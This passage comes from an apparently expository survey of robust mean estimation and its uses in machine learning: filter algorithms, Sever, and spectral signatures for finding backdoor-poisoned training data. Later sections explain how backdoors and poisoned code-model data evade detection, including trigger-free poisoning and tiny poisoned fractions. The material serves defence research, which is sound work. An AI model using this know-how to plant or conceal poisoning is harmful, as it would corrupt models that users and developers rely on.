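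Diakonikolas and colleagues did include a RANSAC version of the minimum volume ellipsoid, but their released script for it appears to contain a mistake. It draws 1,000 random subsets and should keep the one that gives the smallest ellipsoid. But it never updates its record of the smallest volume, so every new subset counts as an improvement and the script returns the last one. At d = 100, this means estimating the covariance from 2,000 random points, including corrupted ones. Even if all 2,000 were inliers, sampling error alone would be about 2.2, three times the error from the full set of inliers. The RANSAC results for the covariance and for the map of Europe therefore provide almost no evidence about the minimum volume ellipsoid.

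The RANSAC script for the mean seems to have a different fault. When it counts how many points agree with a candidate mean, it compares only the first coordinate of each point with all the coordinates of the candidate. Correct scoring could hardly have helped, though, because there is no good candidate to find. At d = 100 the script draws subsets of 28,326 points, and in samples that large the corrupted share is always very close to 10%, so none of the 100 subsets it tries would be appreciably cleaner than the full data.

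The optimisation-based methods were also at a disadvantage in the genetic experiment. Two were too slow for the full data, so the authors ran them on a random 100 of the 1,541 records. One of these two and the faster method, which used all the records, are designed for errors scattered through the table, but here a tenth of the records were bad throughout. LRV is the exception among the rival methods. The authors ran it with its creators' code, and it came second on the generated data and close to the filter on the genetic data.

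The released scripts also differ from the paper in the inliers' large variance in the second covariance design, which is 11 in the main text, 101 in the appendix and 100 in the script. According to its instructions, the code reproduces the figures only approximately. The scripts also run a single trial at each dimension. This matters little for the mean, because with at least 100,000 points the inlier mean's error would vary by only a few thousandths between trials, far less than the gaps between the filter and the methods that fail. It matters more for the close comparison between the filter and LRV. When Anderson and Phillips (2025) re-created the noise from the mean experiment in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, they averaged five runs per setting.

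## Later tests by others and uses in machine learning

The 2017 experiment on the mean used 1,000 points per dimension. Many datasets have far fewer, and a collection of word or image vectors may have more dimensions than records. Anderson and Phillips therefore compared eleven estimators on smaller samples, usually with 500 points in 500 dimensions and ε = 0.1.

When they re-created the 2017 noise with plenty of data, the filter's error was almost the same as that of the inlier mean, as Diakonikolas and colleagues had reported. But below a certain sample size, the filter's error suddenly rose far above that of the plain mean.

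### Why the filter fails when data is scarce

The table gives average errors over five runs with Gaussian inliers in 500 dimensions. The plain mean's errors suggest that the corrupted points formed one tight cluster, about as far from the true mean as the inliers are. The last row is calculated and shows what chance alone would produce.

| Estimator | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points | Seconds for 500 points |
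|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| LRV | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Inlier mean | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |

The filter fails because of its stopping rule. The published program stops once the top eigenvalue is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. But the top eigenvalue of clean Gaussian data is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n equals d. The filter therefore treats clean data as corrupted and deletes inliers. Each deletion shrinks the sample, which raises the top eigenvalue expected by chance, so the filter continues until only a handful of points remain. An error of 13.49 is about what averaging three inliers would give.

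By the same formula, clean data passes the test only when n is at least about 11 times d. The 2017 experiments used 1,000 points per dimension, which gives clean data a top eigenvalue of about 1.06, so they could not have revealed the problem. The failure is also consistent with the theorem, which requires about d/ε² points, or 50,000 in this case.

Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is about 6 when n and d are both 500. By calculation, a tight cluster containing a tenth of the points could then shift the mean by about 0.6 without being detected. That is less than the 1.05 error from chance, so the looser test adds little error.

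They also varied the ε that the user enters from 1% to 46% while keeping the true value at 20%. The corrected filter's error hardly changed, so a poor guess at ε does much less harm when estimating the mean than in the covariance program. When an adversary deleted the most extreme tenth of the points in one direction, no method did better than the plain mean.

Anderson and Phillips also found that median of means often did nearly as well as the corrected filter. This method splits the data into ten groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages. The result is harder to accept because corrupted points that fall into the groups at random shift every group's average by about the same amount, and so shift the median too, however large the sample is. The method can remove the shift only if most of the corrupted points land in a few groups. This was probably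 because they sat together at the end of the file and the program did not shuffle the records.

### Averages of word and image embeddings

Anderson and Phillips then used embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words or images. They had ChatGPT write 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean a branch of study. Four language models (MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT) converted each use of the word into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the average "farmland" vector from a sample in which up to 45% of the vectors came from the other sense.

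Even the corrected filter did much worse than the plain mean with all four models. It also did worse when every sentence used the word in the same sense, so applying it as a precaution would have made estimates from clean data less accurate. Results were similar for cat images mixed with dog images, using four image models with 512 to 2,048 dimensions. The filter still failed when given more data (5,000 images in 512 dimensions). However, it matched the plain mean on a small set of pleasant words mixed with unpleasant ones.

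The filter's test assumes that clean data has variance 1 in every direction. Nobody knows the true covariance of these embeddings, so Anderson and Phillips could only rescale the data to make the average variance 1. If clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, the filter wrongly treats the high variance as a sign of corruption.

Their tests on generated data suggest that this matters more than whether the data are Gaussian. The corrected filter was nearly as accurate as the inlier mean when the measurements followed Laplace or Poisson distributions with equal variance in every direction. With a heavy-tailed t-distribution, it was more accurate than the inlier mean. This fits the theory that Kamath surveys, in which the same algorithmic ideas handle both corruption and heavy tails. But the filter did poorly when the inliers came from three Gaussians with centres along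 one line, which gives clean data a very large variance in that direction.

A possible remedy, which Diakonikolas and Kane discuss in their 2023 textbook, is to estimate the covariance robustly first and use it to rescale the data. Anderson and Phillips did not test this. The known guarantee for Gaussian covariance requires about d²/ε² points, or nearly 15 million for the smallest of the four language models. Anderson and Phillips had 400 sentences.

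### Scoring points in many directions

Quantum entropy scoring did best on embeddings. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) derived it from the filter in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The filter examines only one direction per round, so it may need as many as d rounds. Quantum entropy scoring instead takes a weighted average of each point's squared distances from the mean along all the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

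The weights grow exponentially with the variance in each direction. At the usual setting, compared with a direction that has almost no variance, the direction of largest variance gets about 55 times the weight, and a direction with half the largest variance gets about 7 times the weight. A lower setting brings the score closer to ordinary distance from the mean, and a higher one brings it closer to the filter's score. Dong and colleagues proved that a version of this method needs only about (log d)² rounds.

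Dong and colleagues do not give the constants in their method's stopping threshold, so Anderson and Phillips first used the filter's original threshold and got an error of 20.81 in the 500-point test. With the corrected threshold, the error fell to 1.04. On the "field" vectors and the cat images, the method nearly matched the inlier mean, but only when Anderson and Phillips stopped it after it had removed a fraction 2ε of the data. Without that rule, it kept deleting inliers and did much worse. The same rule barely helped the filter, so the method's better scoring also matters. The user must still supply a value of ε that is not too low.

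The ranking of the two methods changes from test to test. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Outlier-Sparsity Minimization*, Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli (2021) placed two clusters of corrupted points among 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.2. After careful tuning, the filter had an error of 0.131 and quantum entropy scoring had an error of 0.492. Their optimisation method had an error of 0.007, measured against the average of the data before corruption. When Anderson and Phillips ran a method by the same three researchers on 500 points in 500 dimensions, it took about 20 minutes and was slightly less accurate than the corrected filter, which took 0.2 seconds.

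Dong and colleagues dealt with unknown covariance by assuming access to clean data. To find about 500 images with artificial dead pixels among 4,500 normal ones, they first rescaled the images using the covariance of about 5,000 other clean images. This is reasonable for detecting outliers, but an analyst who only wanted the mean could just average the clean images.

### From averages to trained models

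Five of the 2017 paper's six authors soon moved from estimation to training models, working with Jacob Steinhardt. In *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), they wrote that "the promise of practical high-dimensional robust estimation is yet to be realized". They credited the 2017 paper with a practical implementation, but only for estimating means and covariances. The original six were more confident by 2021, when they called their algorithm "highly practical in a variety of settings" in the abstract of *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, published in a magazine for computing professionals.

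Sever applies the filter to gradients. A training example's gradient gives the direction and strength with which that example would push the model's parameters. Training settles where these pushes average to zero. If 1% of the examples are planted and they hold the model away from where the inliers would take it, their average push must be 99 times as large as the inliers' average push, and in the opposite direction. This creates a large variance in one direction, which the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix can reveal.

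The method trains a model as usual, computes each example's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples whose gradients lie farthest along that direction and trains again. If the clean gradients have bounded variance, the remaining error in the average gradient is provably at most of order √ε, regardless of the number of parameters. The experiments used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the examples in each round, for a fixed number of rounds.

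In one experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 emails, each described by 5,116 features. They compared Sever with six alternatives: removing nothing, RANSAC, and four rules that remove examples with unusual features, large losses or large gradients. Without planted emails, the classifier's error was 3%. With 1% planted, Sever's error was at most 7.34% across 96 variants of the attack, while the worst errors of the alternatives ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. Sever did not fail even though there were more features than emails. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, which limits how much data it can delete, much like the stopping rule that kept quantum entropy scoring from failing.

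With 3% planted emails, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Some planted emails had no gradient at first because the classifier already labelled them as the attacker wanted, so Sever could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the attacks that had produced high errors. But the researchers added that round after seeing the errors on clean test data, and someone without trustworthy test data would not know it was needed.

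In the other experiment on real data, the researchers trained a model to predict how strongly chemical compounds affect a protein, using 3,084 records with 410 features each. With 10% planted data, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, slightly lower than the best alternative's 1.51. The worst alternative had an error of 2.33, and training on uncorrupted data gave 1.23. Several alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mostly deleted good records. The researchers also used the 2017 filter to centre the data before training.

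Sever did better than its rivals in both experiments, but the experiments used only linear models. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the method can also handle neural networks, and they prove a guarantee that covers them if the gradients are well behaved. But they acknowledge that real data often has very large variance in a few directions, which violates the assumption behind Sever. The same problem affected the filter on embeddings.

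### Looking for poisoned examples inside a network

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker teaches a model by adding poisoned examples to its training data. The model works normally unless its input contains a trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the attack. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) adapted the filter's central idea to find the poisoned examples. Li also co-wrote the 2017 paper.

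They first train a network on the suspect data and record its internal representation of each example, the vector of numbers in one of its later layers. For each label, they find the direction in which these vectors vary most, remove the examples farthest along it, and train a new network on the rest. A trigger reliably predicts the attacker's chosen label, so training tends to amplify it in the representation, whereas the natural variation between images hides it in the raw pixels.

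Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added poisoned images amounting to 5% or 10% of one class. In their main results, the trigger worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images before cleaning. After cleaning, the network's error on those images was within about one percentage point of the error of a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the cleaning missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, too few to keep the backdoor working.

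Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods, a group in which they include Sever, and found that these did not reliably detect the poisoned images. This is probably because a network that has learned the backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, so these examples have small gradients.

Their mathematical guarantee requires the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the poisoned share. With ε = 0.05, the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart, and the required distance grows as ε shrinks.

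In 2021, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues introduced SPECTRE, which addresses the problem of unequal variance directly by using a robust estimate of the covariance to make poisoned examples stand out more. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports an independent test of SPECTRE on training sets compressed into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned examples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%. Although the setting was unusual, these results show that a robust covariance estimate does not guarantee a visible gap between clean and poisoned examples.

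### Language models and federated learning

These methods are still among the standard defences against poisoned data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists spectral signatures among the defences that clean data before training. Among those that act during training, it lists the method from a 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, apparently Sever. Test results on models that write computer code have been less encouraging than the original results on images.

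*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested spectral signatures on three code-writing models, two of which are tiny by current standards, with about 220 million parameters. The poisoned examples paired ordinary task descriptions with insecure code and contained no trigger. Neither spectral signatures nor a method that looks for clusters in the representations could reliably separate them from clean examples. A tool that scans code for known security flaws also missed some poisoned examples and flagged some clean ones. Filtering by variance can miss harmful examples because it finds only those that differ from the rest in a consistent way.

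*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) notes that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not necessarily grow with the amount of training data. In a very large dataset, the poisoned fraction ε can therefore be tiny. A tiny ε can hardly move an estimate of the mean, but it also makes poisoned examples harder to find because they add so little to the overall variance.

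Other recent work applies the same ideas to smaller collections, where a few bad examples make up a larger share. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) uses spectral signatures to screen the examples in a language model's prompt, in this case social media posts about health. It takes the representations from MiniLM, a small separate model, so it doesn't need to train a network on the suspect data first.

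*GradSentry* (2026) screens the data used to fine-tune language models, that is, to train them further for a particular task. Like Sever, it examines gradients, but Sever looks for a direction that many poisoned examples share, while GradSentry scores each example by how widely its own gradient spreads over different directions. An example's score therefore does not depend on how many other examples are poisoned. The theory is that a poisoned example teaches the model two things at once, which makes its gradient spread more widely.

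Federated learning is closer to the original problem of estimating a mean. Many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which averages them. A few malicious devices can distort that average just as planted points do. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) cites both the 2017 paper and SPECTRE. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) also deals with averages in which some participants submit false values.
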